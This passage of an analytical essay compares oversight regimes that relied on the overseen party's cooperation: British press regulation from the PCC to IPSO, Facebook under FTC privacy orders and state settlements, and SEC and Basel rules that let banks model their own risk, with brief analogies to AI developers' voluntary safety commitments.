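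On 4 July 2011 the *Guardian* reported that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The PCC withdrew its 2009 report two days later. Peta Buscombe, the PCC's former chair, told the Leveson Inquiry that she had never been comfortable putting her name to the report (Cooper 2012, *Buscombe "regrets" PCC phone hacking report*). Advertisers deserted the *News of the World*, and its owner, Rupert Murdoch's News International, published the last issue on 10 July.

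Public disgust had achieved in a week what the PCC had not managed in four years. But that disgust depended on reporters, lawyers and a few politicians who had kept going after two official-looking reports said there was little to find. The punishment was also less complete than it looked, because the same owner launched a Sunday edition of the *Sun* in February 2012.

### Leveson's diagnosis

In his November 2012 report, Leveson blamed the PCC's structure more than its people. The PCC presented itself as a regulator but was actually a mediator, and a reasonably good one. Its staff of sixteen worked hard and often settled complaints to the complainant's satisfaction. When photographers kept taking pictures of the young twins of Kate and Gerry McCann, whose other daughter had disappeared, the PCC quickly stopped them.

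The newspaper industry controlled almost everything the PCC depended on. Newspapers funded it through the Press Board of Finance, which also appointed its chair, and a committee of editors wrote its code. The board said it had never refused a request for more money. Leveson thought this missed the point, and agreed with the journalism professor Roy Greenslade that the board had no need to interfere in individual cases because the PCC's leaders knew who paid them. An internal review in 2010 found that the PCC's budget had not grown in real terms for five years, although its workload had increased significantly.

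Membership of the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) was voluntary. In January 2011 Northern & Shell, publisher of the *Daily Express*, stopped paying its contribution, and the PCC could no longer deal with complaints about its titles. The Leveson Inquiry's *Conclusions and Recommendations for Future Regulation of the Press* said that no new system would be effective unless it covered all significant news publishers. Even Paul Dacre, editor of the *Daily Mail*, had said that Parliament should help compel owners to take part, although he later backed away from this.

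The industry proposed a replacement with contracts, an investigations arm and the power to fine. Leveson accepted that this was an improvement, but objected that the industry would still control the funding and serving editors would still help judge complaints. He doubted that the investigation procedure "could ever be used effectively" because it was so slow and open to appeal. He wanted the industry to organise an independent regulator, and a separate body with legal backing to check that the regulator met set standards.

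### The charter and IPSO

Cameron, now Prime Minister, did not want a press law. In 2013 the main parties instead agreed on a royal charter, a formal grant from the monarch, which created the Press Recognition Panel to approve regulators. Parliament did pass one law to encourage newspapers to join an approved regulator. Under section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, a publisher that had not joined one would normally have had to pay both sides' legal costs when somebody sued it, even if it won.

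Newspapers raised a serious objection to section 40, that a wealthy claimant could ruin an honest paper by suing it and losing. Press Gazette, a trade publication, describes the section as a tool to get publishers to join Impress, the only regulator that the panel has approved. Ministers never brought section 40 into force, and Parliament repealed it in May 2024. Much of Impress's early money came from a family charity of Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the *News of the World*, so editors who disliked the charter could say that Impress was not independent either.

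Most large publishers joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which the industry launched in 2014 and never put forward for approval. IPSO can fine a publisher up to £1 million. But by May 2026 it had never fined anyone or opened a standards investigation, its procedure for serious failures, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026). The panel criticises IPSO and oversees the alternative to it, but these points are a matter of record.

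The complaint statistics are harder to judge. The *IPSO Annual Report* (2026) states that IPSO resolved more than two-thirds of investigated complaints in the public's favour. The panel replies that fewer than 1 per cent of all complaints end in a finding that a paper broke the code. Both claims fit the figures in Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors' Code breaches in 2025* (2026). IPSO received 6,534 complaints in 2025, of which it upheld 53 and another 193 were settled. Those 246 are 68 per cent of the 364 investigated complaints that were not duplicates, but less than 4 per cent of all complaints received. Neither percentage is much of a guide to how newspapers behave, because hundreds of people may complain about the same article and many complaints concern nothing in the code.

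IPSO's unused powers are better evidence. IPSO found that the *Telegraph* titles had broken the code twelve times in 2025, but it did not open a standards investigation. Sparkes and Chivers (2026) argue in *Untrusted and unaccountable* that IPSO sets too high a threshold by requiring breaches to be both serious and systemic. IPSO prefers persuasion, which sometimes works. After concerns arose about a freelance journalist's articles on the war in Gaza, the *Jewish Chronicle* removed them and apologised, and IPSO worked with the paper on its standards. But IPSO's members have had more than a decade to learn that they are unlikely to face anything worse than persuasion if they ignore it.

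Leaving is also still free. The *Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and the *Independent* belong to neither IPSO nor Impress and handle complaints themselves.

The argument revived in 2026 after the death of Jason Arday, a former Cambridge professor. More than fifty MPs and peers asked IPSO to investigate newspapers' coverage of allegations against him (Barber, 2026, *More than 50 MPs and peers call for press regulator to investigate*). In September, when asked whether she would back press regulation, Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy said the government was "not neutral" on protecting the public (Taylor, 2026, *Nandy says UK Government is 'not neutral' amid press regulation call*). Dinnage (2026), in *Why Hugh Grant is the last person Burnham should listen to*, calls the campaign for tighter rules an attempt to censor newspapers.

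### Why the studios obeyed and the newspapers did not

The studios believed the threat of a law because several states already had official film censors, and until 1952 the Constitution did not protect them from more censorship. British newspaper editors had less reason to believe such threats, having seen governments warn them, hold an inquiry and then back down. Even after Parliament passed the costs penalty, ministers left it unused for eleven years.

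The studios paid for Breen's office and newspapers paid for the PCC, so industry funding alone doesn't explain the difference between the two enforcers, but the industries also had different incentives. One indecent film could provoke a boycott of all the studios, so each studio had a reason to want Breen to be strict with the others. A newspaper had little reason to think it would lose readers because a rival had hacked a phone, and a strict PCC might have left all newspapers with fewer stories.

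A studio that left Hays's association before 1948 would have lost access to the best cinemas in the country. Northern & Shell lost nothing comparable when it left the PCC, and AI developers can abandon their voluntary safety pledges in much the same way. Newspapers had no gatekeeper like the one browser makers later became for websites. Advertisers were the nearest candidates, and a parliamentary committee suggested that they could refuse to buy space in papers outside the regulator, but nobody organised such a boycott.

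The two enforcers also had to detect different kinds of offence. Breen could see a film's offence on the screen before audiences did. Phone hacking happened before a story was written, so a reader or regulator could read the printed story and find no trace of it.

A press regulator with Breen's powers would have to read articles before publication. Leveson ruled out any power to stop a newspaper from publishing, and the films that Breen altered or prevented are a good argument for Leveson's caution. A power to demand emails and payment records would have been more useful against phone hacking. It would not require anyone to approve articles, although the records could expose a reporter's confidential sources.

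## Facebook under the Federal Trade Commission's privacy orders

Facebook had a stronger overseer than British newspapers did. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American laws against deceptive business practices and monopolies, and can demand a company's documents and take it to court. Since 2012 Facebook has been under an FTC privacy order that requires regular checks by an outside firm. The company, renamed Meta in 2021, is now also a large AI developer, so its record under the order is unusually relevant.

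### The twenty-year order

In November 2011 the FTC issued an eight-count complaint against Facebook. The FTC alleged that when users restricted information to "Friends Only", the apps their friends used could still collect it. It also alleged that Facebook shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to, and that it claimed to certify the security of "Verified Apps" but did not.

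Facebook settled without admitting any of this, and it paid nothing. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but the settlement allowed it to seek penalties of up to $16,000 per violation if Facebook broke the consent order. The FTC made the order final on 10 August 2012, over the dissent of one commissioner, Thomas Rosch, who objected to letting Facebook deny the charges while settling them.

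For twenty years, Facebook could not misrepresent how private its users' information was. It had to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings, and cut off access to deleted material within 30 days. It also had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an outside firm assess it, first within 180 days and then every two years.

Someone with access to Facebook's software could check whether the company had complied with the ban on misrepresentation by comparing what it told users with what the software did. The duty to run a privacy programme was much vaguer. Facebook designed the programme and chose its controls (the procedures meant to protect users' data), and the assessor then judged the company largely by those controls.

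### What the assessor tested

Facebook chose and paid the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments. The FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, but the Daily Herald reported that the agency's leaders and veterans recognised potential conflicts of interest. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, said of the arrangement that "we've been trying to do it on the cheap". Company auditors have a similar conflict, because their clients pay them too.

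These checks were narrower than the word "audits", which the FTC's announcement used, suggests. Facebook's management asserted that the company had a privacy programme with working controls, and PwC tested the controls and then gave an opinion on that assertion. PwC did not have to trace which outsiders were receiving users' data or check whether Facebook's public statements about privacy were true.

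The FTC heavily redacted the assessments it released, so outsiders cannot tell how much PwC relied on Facebook's unverified claims. But when the FTC revised its order in 2019, it required the assessor to gather its own facts and not rely primarily on management's assertions, probably because it was dissatisfied with the earlier assessments.

In its first assessment, in 2013, PwC saw little evidence that Facebook checked whether device makers with access to user data were following the company's rules, but it still passed the privacy programme. The finding became public only in 2018, through Senator Ron Wyden.

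### Cambridge Analytica and the favourable assessment

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, put a personality quiz on Facebook. A few hundred thousand people installed it, and the app also collected data about their friends, giving Kogan information from as many as 87 million profiles. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm whose clients later included Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. After the *Guardian* reported on the firm in December 2015, Facebook told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and accepted their assurances that they had. Facebook did not tell most affected users until 2018, when a former Cambridge Analytica employee went to the press.

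PwC's third assessment covered 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017, according to Firstpost's *Facebook's privacy practices were cleared by PwC*, so Facebook learned of the misuse well within that period. A redacted copy obtained by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2018) shows that PwC still concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness".

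The finding makes some sense because Kogan mostly used access that Facebook had given him. Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends, so the quiz could work without any of Facebook's controls failing. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing the data on. The FTC later alleged that Facebook did not generally screen developers and only required them to accept its terms when they registered an app. An assessor could confirm that developers had accepted the terms without learning what any of them did with the data.

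PwC's opinion also covered the programme as a whole and gave only "reasonable assurance", which allows for individual failures. It isn't clear whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica, or had to, as 9to5Mac noted. Much of the data collection took place in 2014, before this assessment period, although EPIC's *FOIA Cases* dates it from 2014 to 2016. Even so, an assessment that can miss the largest known misuse of a company's data is of little use to a regulator that relies on it.

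### The $5 billion settlement

The FTC opened an investigation in March 2018 and announced a new settlement in July 2019. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had begun to break the first order almost immediately. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a notice on its main privacy page that friends' apps could receive a user's information, but it kept sharing the information. In April 2014 it promised to stop giving developers data about users' friends, but some developers kept their access until at least June 2018. The FTC also alleged that Facebook was less consistent in punishing developers who broke its rules when it was making money from them, and that it targeted advertising using phone numbers people had supplied for account security. Facebook again settled without admitting the allegations.

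The penalty was $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest previous privacy or data-security penalty anywhere. It came to 9 per cent of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, or a little under three months' profit. Facebook could easily afford it, since its revenue grew by about $15 billion in 2019.

The new order, also for twenty years, tried to change who made decisions about privacy:

- A board committee of independent directors oversees the privacy programme, and only that committee can remove the compliance officers who run it.
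- Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the company is complying. A false certification exposes them personally to civil and criminal penalties.
- The FTC can approve or remove the outside assessor, and Facebook may not mislead it.
- Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch, and report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users within 30 days.

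These duties were more specific than those of 2012. But Zuckerberg still held most of the shareholder votes, so he could decide who sat on the board. MPR News (2019) reported that some experts had expected the FTC to fine him directly or seriously limit his authority.

The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. The majority, Joe Simons, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, argued that the FTC got more from the settlement than it could reasonably expect to win in court, and got it years sooner. They also said that the FTC had no power to change Facebook's business as it pleased, because Congress had never passed a general privacy law.

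Rohit Chopra, who dissented, argued that Facebook broke the first order because it earned its money by collecting data to target advertising, and that the settlement did not change this incentive. He thought the fine might be smaller than what Facebook had gained from its violations. Rebecca Slaughter would have sued both the company and Zuckerberg, partly because a trial would have made evidence public. Both dissenters objected that the settlement released Facebook and its executives from liability too broadly.

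The majority was probably right that a court would not have imposed a much larger fine, given the precedents. The dissenters had the better argument on future conduct, because the order governed how Facebook made and documented decisions about data but mostly let it keep collecting what it liked. Timothy Kelly, the federal judge who approved the deal in April 2020, called the alleged violations "stunning" and questioned whether the law was adequate.

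### The attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC said Meta had broken the new order too. It alleged that the company had misled parents about whom their children could talk to in its Messenger Kids app, and had misrepresented how much data some developers could get. It also said the new outside assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The FTC proposed to stop Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, and to bar new products until the assessor confirmed that the programme fully complied. Meta called the proposal a political stunt.

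The company then disputed the FTC's power to change the order. It asked Kelly to stop the FTC, and he declined in November 2023. Two days later the company filed a constitutional challenge, arguing among other things that the FTC could not act as both prosecutor and judge and that the company was entitled to a jury. Another judge refused to halt the FTC's proceeding while that case went on. The dispute over jurisdiction continued in November 2026, when a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge in Washington that the court, not the FTC, had exclusive authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

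Meta may be right on the law, and few companies would settle with an agency that could rewrite the settlement whenever it liked. But the FTC proposed to protect teenagers' data three and a half years ago, which is a long time in this industry, and children who were thirteen then are now at least sixteen.

### A jury looks at Cambridge Analytica

In August 2026, forty-six states and two territories gave up their own claims against Meta over Cambridge Analytica in return for a shared $459.3 million. The release covers even claims based on facts not yet known. Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, found these terms inside a much larger settlement over harm to young users.

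New Mexico went to trial instead. In September a jury found that 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives were wilfully deceptive, including nine about its response to Cambridge Analytica (Hendrix, 2026, *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*). The jury counted 2.1 million violations, roughly the state's population, for each of the 11 statements that had appeared in major news outlets. For each of the other 15 it counted about 1.4 million, the estimated number of Facebook users in the state.

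At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been $219 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reported that the judge reduced it to $25 billion, which will grow by 15 per cent a year until Meta pays. Meta is appealing. Its lawyers had argued for no more than $3.4 billion, and they point out that the jury did not find that any New Mexican had heard the statements or been harmed by them. This seems a serious objection to the count of violations, and so to the amount, but a weaker one to the finding that the company deceived people.

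New Mexico's lawyers had argued that only a sum large enough to affect Meta's share price would change its behaviour. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reported that the shares were up 2 per cent after the announcement. But Meta was due to report its earnings that afternoon, so the rise is weak evidence of the penalty's effect.

### Did the orders change what Facebook did?

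There is a good case that the 2012 order mainly produced paperwork. Facebook delivered its assessments on time but, according to the FTC, did several things the order forbade. The allegations alone do not prove this, because Facebook settled them. The New Mexico verdict is stronger evidence because a jury heard both sides and found that Facebook had deceived the public about privacy years after it promised not to.

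Facebook cut off most apps' access to data about users' friends in 2015, three years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. This was an improvement, and the FTC's 2012 order may have contributed to it. But Facebook also had commercial reasons to control what data developers could take, and it made exceptions for some developers.

The 2019 order seems to have had more effect. By January 2025 Meta said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019 and had more than 3,000 people working mainly on privacy. These are the company's own figures, and they measure effort, not results. The assessments are better evidence of the order's effect. PwC had passed Facebook's programme three times, but the assessor working under the new rules reported gaps that the FTC could use against the company. Assessors appear to be harder to satisfy when they have to do their own testing and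 the regulator can remove them.

In 2021 Meta shut down Facebook's face-recognition system and deleted the templates of more than a billion faces. The 2019 order had required users' consent for new uses of face recognition, but Facebook had also just paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law on biometric data. The Illinois law probably mattered more, because it lets individuals sue for a fixed sum per violation.

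NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to have AI systems carry out up to 90 per cent of its product risk assessments, many of which staff had previously done. Meta said people would still decide novel and complex cases. Automated reviews might be more consistent than hurried human ones, but they could also meet the order's requirement for a documented review without anyone thinking hard about the product.

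### The antitrust case

In December 2020 the FTC tried a different approach and sued to make Facebook sell Instagram and WhatsApp. It had reviewed and allowed both purchases, in 2012 and 2014. The reasoning resembled Baxter's in the AT&T case. If users could leave for a rival, Facebook would have its own reason to treat them well, and the FTC would have less to supervise.

To win, the FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the case, not just when it bought the two companies. It defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. Judge James Boasberg rejected that definition in November 2025. People spent only 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time looking at content from friends. They spent most of the rest on videos and other posts from strangers, much like those on TikTok. The FTC appealed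 in January 2026.

AT&T's local lines remained a bottleneck throughout the seven years the government took to win the company's break-up, but social media changed a great deal in the five years between the FTC's antitrust complaint against Facebook and the ruling. TikTok did not exist when Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp, but by 2025 its success was a large part of Meta's defence.

### The states and young users

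Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing features that addict children and of hiding the harm. They had begun investigating after the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 on internal company research that a former employee had leaked. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, before Zuckerberg had to testify, Meta settled with 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). The judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026)).

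The headline figure includes about $5 billion that Meta will owe only if its rivals accept comparable duties and payments. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put the guaranteed payments at $12 billion. Measured against the previous year's revenue, even the full amount is no heavier than the FTC's penalty of 2019:

| Payment | Amount | Previous year's revenue | Share |
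|---|---|---|---|
| FTC penalty, 2019 | $5 billion | $55.8 billion | 9% |
| Youth settlement, guaranteed part, 2026 | $12 billion | $201 billion | 6% |
| Youth settlement, maximum, 2026 | $17.1 billion | $201 billion | 9% |
| New Mexico privacy penalty, 2026, under appeal | $25 billion | $201 billion | 12% |

The settlement's design changes may matter more than the money. By default, users under 18 get two hours a day, which only a parent can change, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. (Shahid, 2026, *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*). Meta must also hide like counts by default, stop push notifications during school hours, and within a year develop a way to tell children, teenagers and adults apart. Anyone with a teenager's account can check whether Instagram blocks access at midnight, but users had no such way to check a "comprehensive privacy program".

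If TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under equivalent rules, Meta will extend the night-time block and tighten the daily limit. Like the film studios, it is more willing to give up profitable practices when its competitors have to do the same. The states have a financial reason to pursue those competitors, because they collect more money from Meta if they succeed.

An outside auditor will again check compliance, with more independence and access than PwC had. The states and Meta must agree on the auditor, who can examine raw data and internal documents and take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents and independent researchers are unlikely to see the findings.

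*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports differing opinions of the deal. In interviews, Holly Grosshans of the children's group Common Sense Media welcomed the time limits and safer defaults, but would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could see more of the evidence. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University objected that teenagers must opt in to a feed without personalised recommendations, and said that few users ever change a default. The deal also leaves endless scrolling in place.

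Civil-liberties groups have a different objection. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, David Greene (2026) argues in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* that the settlement is bad for all internet users. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that checking ages would force Meta to collect much more data about everyone. Measures meant to protect teenagers could therefore worsen the privacy harms that the FTC has been trying to control since 2011. Critics also argue that courts would have struck down some of these rules on free-speech grounds if a legislature had passed them. Because Meta agreed to the rules, it is unclear whether anyone else can challenge them.

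The settlement does not cover claims by individuals and school districts, and New Mexico and Florida did not join it. In New Mexico, Meta faces a separate child-safety judgment of $375 million in penalties and $567 million for a fund to address harm to young people. Florida has asked a state court to order age checks and limits on addictive features, arguing that the settlement proves Meta can provide them (Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features*). Within about two months of the settlement, nearly every state attorney general, including many whose states had signed it, was urging Congress to pass further protections for minors (Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*).

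## Banks that measured their own risk, 2004 to the present

Facebook designed the privacy programme that PwC then checked. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators gave large banks a more important role by letting them estimate how risky their own assets were. Those estimates determined how much capital each bank had to hold.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders rather than to depositors or other lenders. A bank with $100 of loans, $95 of debt and $5 of capital can lose $5 and still repay everybody it owes. Shareholders usually want less capital than the public does, because having less of their own money at stake raises their return on it in a good year, while much of the damage in a bad year falls on other people or the government. A capital requirement makes banks hold more than they otherwise would, but it also gives a bank that measures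 its own risk a reason to report little risk. AI developers have the same conflict of interest when they write their own safety frameworks.

### The bargain of 2004

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets, had long regulated the big investment banks' trading subsidiaries but had no authority over their parent companies. By 2004 the parent companies wanted a supervisor, because the European Union was going to restrict their European business unless a regulator at home oversaw each group as a whole.

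In 2004, Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley could choose to join the SEC's Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, and all five did. They let the SEC examine their whole business, and in return their trading subsidiaries could calculate capital with their own mathematical models. Previously, the subsidiaries had followed an SEC schedule that deducted a fixed percentage from the value of each type of security to allow for losses. The SEC expected the models to cut these deductions by about 40 per cent on average, according to the rule quoted in *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (Kwak, 2012).

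Only one commissioner questioned the plan. He pointed out that these were the biggest firms, so "if anything goes wrong, it's going to be an awfully big mess". The plan still passed quickly, according to ProPublica's *SEC Oversight of Investment Banks Was in Shambles*.

The SEC expected each parent to keep capital worth at least 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts safer assets at less than their full value. Each parent also had to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to last a year without unsecured loans, which have no collateral. By 2008 the SEC had about 25 people to check this at five of the world's most complicated companies.

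### Bear Stearns kept to the rules

Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five and was heavily invested in mortgage securities. Two of its hedge funds collapsed in June 2007. In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that it was short of cash, and its lenders stopped lending. By Sunday it had agreed to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase, with financial support from the Federal Reserve.

*SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit of the programme by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, reports that Bear Stearns, by its own figures, met the capital requirement throughout its time in the programme, including that last week. The firm had to keep $5 billion in cash and easily sold securities, and in early March it had $21 billion.

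The requirement allowed for a firm losing access to unsecured loans, but wrongly assumed that lenders would still lend against good collateral. In March 2008 many of them would not. Bear Stearns had planned more realistically than its regulator. By November 2006 it had its own 60-day test, which did not assume such loans would always be available, and it was trying to get lenders to commit to them in advance.

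SEC staff had also seen many of the warning signs. They knew that Bear Stearns held more mortgage securities than its own internal limits allowed, and that the team checking its mortgage models was understaffed and sometimes lacked expertise. They also knew that its leverage was high. The bank had about $33 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' money, so a 3 per cent fall in the value of those assets would have used up nearly all of its capital. The staff discussed such risks with the bank but did not make it reduce them. The Inspector General's outside expert, the finance professor Albert Kyle, found no sign that they had even informally pressed the bank to raise capital before March 2008. The staff acted as though they had no mandate to ask for more while the bank's capital ratio stayed above 10 per cent, although under the international standards behind the programme, supervisors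 were supposed to step in early.

The SEC had also approved four of the five banks before it finished inspecting them, and it had let their internal auditors do work that the rule assigned to outside auditors.

The Inspector General's audit did not try to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed, and it found no specific evidence that any of these failings directly contributed. The Inspector General did call it "entirely possible" that too little capital had made lenders unwilling to lend. The managers of the SEC division responsible rejected the audit as fundamentally flawed. Their director, Erik Sirri, told the Senate that supervisors had not anticipated a run on a well-capitalised securities firm (quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC What Wasn't Working and Why*, 2009). That is probably true and explains the poor liquidity test, but it does not explain why the staff let the mortgage holdings grow.

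By the time the audit came out in September 2008, Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC closed the programme the day after the audit was published. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, concluded in the *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that nobody felt the SEC had a real mandate over the banks because they could leave whenever they liked.

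Cox had a motive to blame the law rather than his own agency, and ProPublica noted that he had offered the programme mild support in Congress as recently as July. His point about the mandate is consistent with the staff's timidity. But Bear Stearns was complying with the programme and never threatened to leave it. It would also have met the requirements of a compulsory programme with the same 10 per cent ratio and liquidity test.

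### Did the 2004 rule raise leverage?

Many accounts of the crisis blame the SEC for lifting a cap on the banks' borrowing in 2004. Lee Pickard, who had held Sirri's job in the 1970s and helped write the original capital rule, told ProPublica he feared the programme was a direct cause of the crisis. Coffee (2009), a law professor, told the Senate that the programme was in effect self-regulation. Sirri replied that the SEC had not undone any leverage restriction.

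Sirri was right in a narrow sense. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in 2009 that the banks had faced no explicit limit on total leverage either before or after they joined. But the schedule of deductions had restrained their trading subsidiaries, and the SEC replaced it with the banks' own models. As Kwak explains, a subsidiary with smaller deductions had capital to spare, which the parent could move to another part of the group and borrow against.

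It is much harder to tell whether the banks did this. GAO compiled the assets that four of the five held for every dollar of shareholders' equity:

| Bank | 1998 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |

All four ratios were higher in 2007 than in 2004. But three of the four banks had ratios of 28 or more in 1998 under the old rule, so they did not need the new one to borrow that heavily. Kwak answers that 1998 is a poor standard of safety because it was a crisis year, in which the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed. SEC staff told GAO that the subsidiaries had generally not used their smaller deductions to take bigger positions, and officials at one of the banks attributed its rising leverage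 to market conditions, though both groups had a stake in the matter. The rule may well have added to the banks' leverage, but nobody has shown how much. There is better evidence for a different criticism, that the SEC gained a view of the parent companies' leverage but did not act on it.

### How an estimate sets a bank's capital

Ordinary commercial banks were also moving to their own risk models. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, writes international capital standards, which bind banks only when national authorities adopt them. Its first agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into a few broad classes. A bank had to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of a company loan, however risky the company was. Riskier loans pay more interest, so this rule encouraged banks to make them.

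The second agreement, Basel II, which banks in Germany began using in 2007, was meant to fix this by tying capital to the risk of each loan. Small banks mostly stayed with fixed weights, the standard approach. A large bank could apply to use the internal ratings-based approach, in which its own models estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year. The supervisor had to approve each model first. In the simpler version, that probability is the only figure the bank supplies for an unsecured loan, and the Basel formula converts it into a capital requirement.

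Suppose a bank lends €10 million, unsecured, to a company whose chance of default it puts at 0.38 per cent:

1. The formula estimates how many such borrowers would default in a terrible year, one that should come about once in a thousand. The answer is about 8.3 per cent.
2. It subtracts the 0.38 per cent that the bank should expect to default in an average year, because the bank ought to cover those losses from its income. That leaves about 7.9 per cent.
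3. It assumes that the bank loses 45 per cent of the money on each unsecured loan that defaults, which brings the figure down to about 3.6 per cent.
4. Adjustments for the length of the loan and for general caution bring it up to 5.19 per cent.

The bank must therefore hold €519,000 of capital against this loan, compared with €800,000 under the standard approach. A lower estimate would reduce the amount further. The saving is largest for borrowers who look very safe, because the curve that links default probability to capital is steepest at low probabilities.

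### The same borrower under two regimes

Germany introduced the system in a way that created something close to an experiment. Banks had to move their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, over as long as five years, as supervisors approved the model for each. During the transition, the capital a bank had to hold depended on its own default estimates for some loans but not for others, and it reported estimates for both.

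*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, the 45 that adopted the new approach made about half of the loans. The paper's central comparison is between two of these 45 banks lending to the same company in the same year, when one bank's estimate determined its capital requirement and the other's did not yet. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year, so if they were only trying to be accurate, the capital rule should not have affected their estimates.

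Banks' estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower where the estimates set their capital. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for differences between banks in each year. If the 0.38 per cent in the example is too low by that much, the correct figure is between 0.49 and 0.54 per cent, and the bank should hold between €585,000 and €609,000 of capital against the loan, which is €66,000 to €90,000 more than its own estimate requires.

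The low estimates were also wrong. For loans under the new approach, the average estimated default probability was 1.8 per cent over the period, while actual default rates ran between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent a year. The crisis alone does not seem to explain the gap, because the same banks' estimates for their other loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The banks also charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, an average of 8.8 per cent against 7.9 per cent on the others. Behn and colleagues could calculate interest rates for only a small part of the sample, but the difference suggests the people pricing the loans knew they were risky.

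Two further results point to incentives as the cause. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates of default risk than banks with plenty did for the same company in the same year. The estimates were also least accurate for the safest-looking borrowers, where a low estimate saved the most capital. The banks predicted that about 6 in 10,000 of these companies would default, and about 53 did.

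Behn and colleagues put actual default rates into the formula and calculated that the banks should have held another €34.7 billion of capital against the unsecured part of these loans, 76 per cent more than they did. About €24.4 billion of that came from the safest-looking group. The total is a rough figure, based on the difference between the banks' estimates and actual defaults, whereas the gap of 22 to 29 per cent is between one bank's estimate and another's.

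Behn and colleagues found that the problem was concentrated in new loans. Banks did not usually lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers when those loans moved to the new approach, and the paper does not accuse the banks of fraud. A loan officer may know that a company's best manager has just left, or that its main customer is unhappy, and somebody has to decide whether to put that into the model. When bad news raises the bank's capital requirement, people probably leave more of it out. A supervisor who inspected the model would still find that it worked as approved. Some banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and no supervisor could check every judgement that went into them.

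The system also favoured the largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage, because only they could afford to build the models. They increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks on the standard approach. Some of that lending was surely useful, and Behn and colleagues do not claim to have weighed the reform's benefits against its costs.

### Supervisors run the test themselves

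By early 2009 investors did not believe what American banks reported about themselves. The Federal Reserve and other supervisors responded with a stress test of the 19 largest. They wrote one scenario for all the banks, a deeper recession with unemployment above 10 per cent and house prices down another 22 per cent. Each bank estimated its own losses in this scenario. The supervisors compared the estimates across banks, corrected those that looked too low, and published the results for each bank in May.

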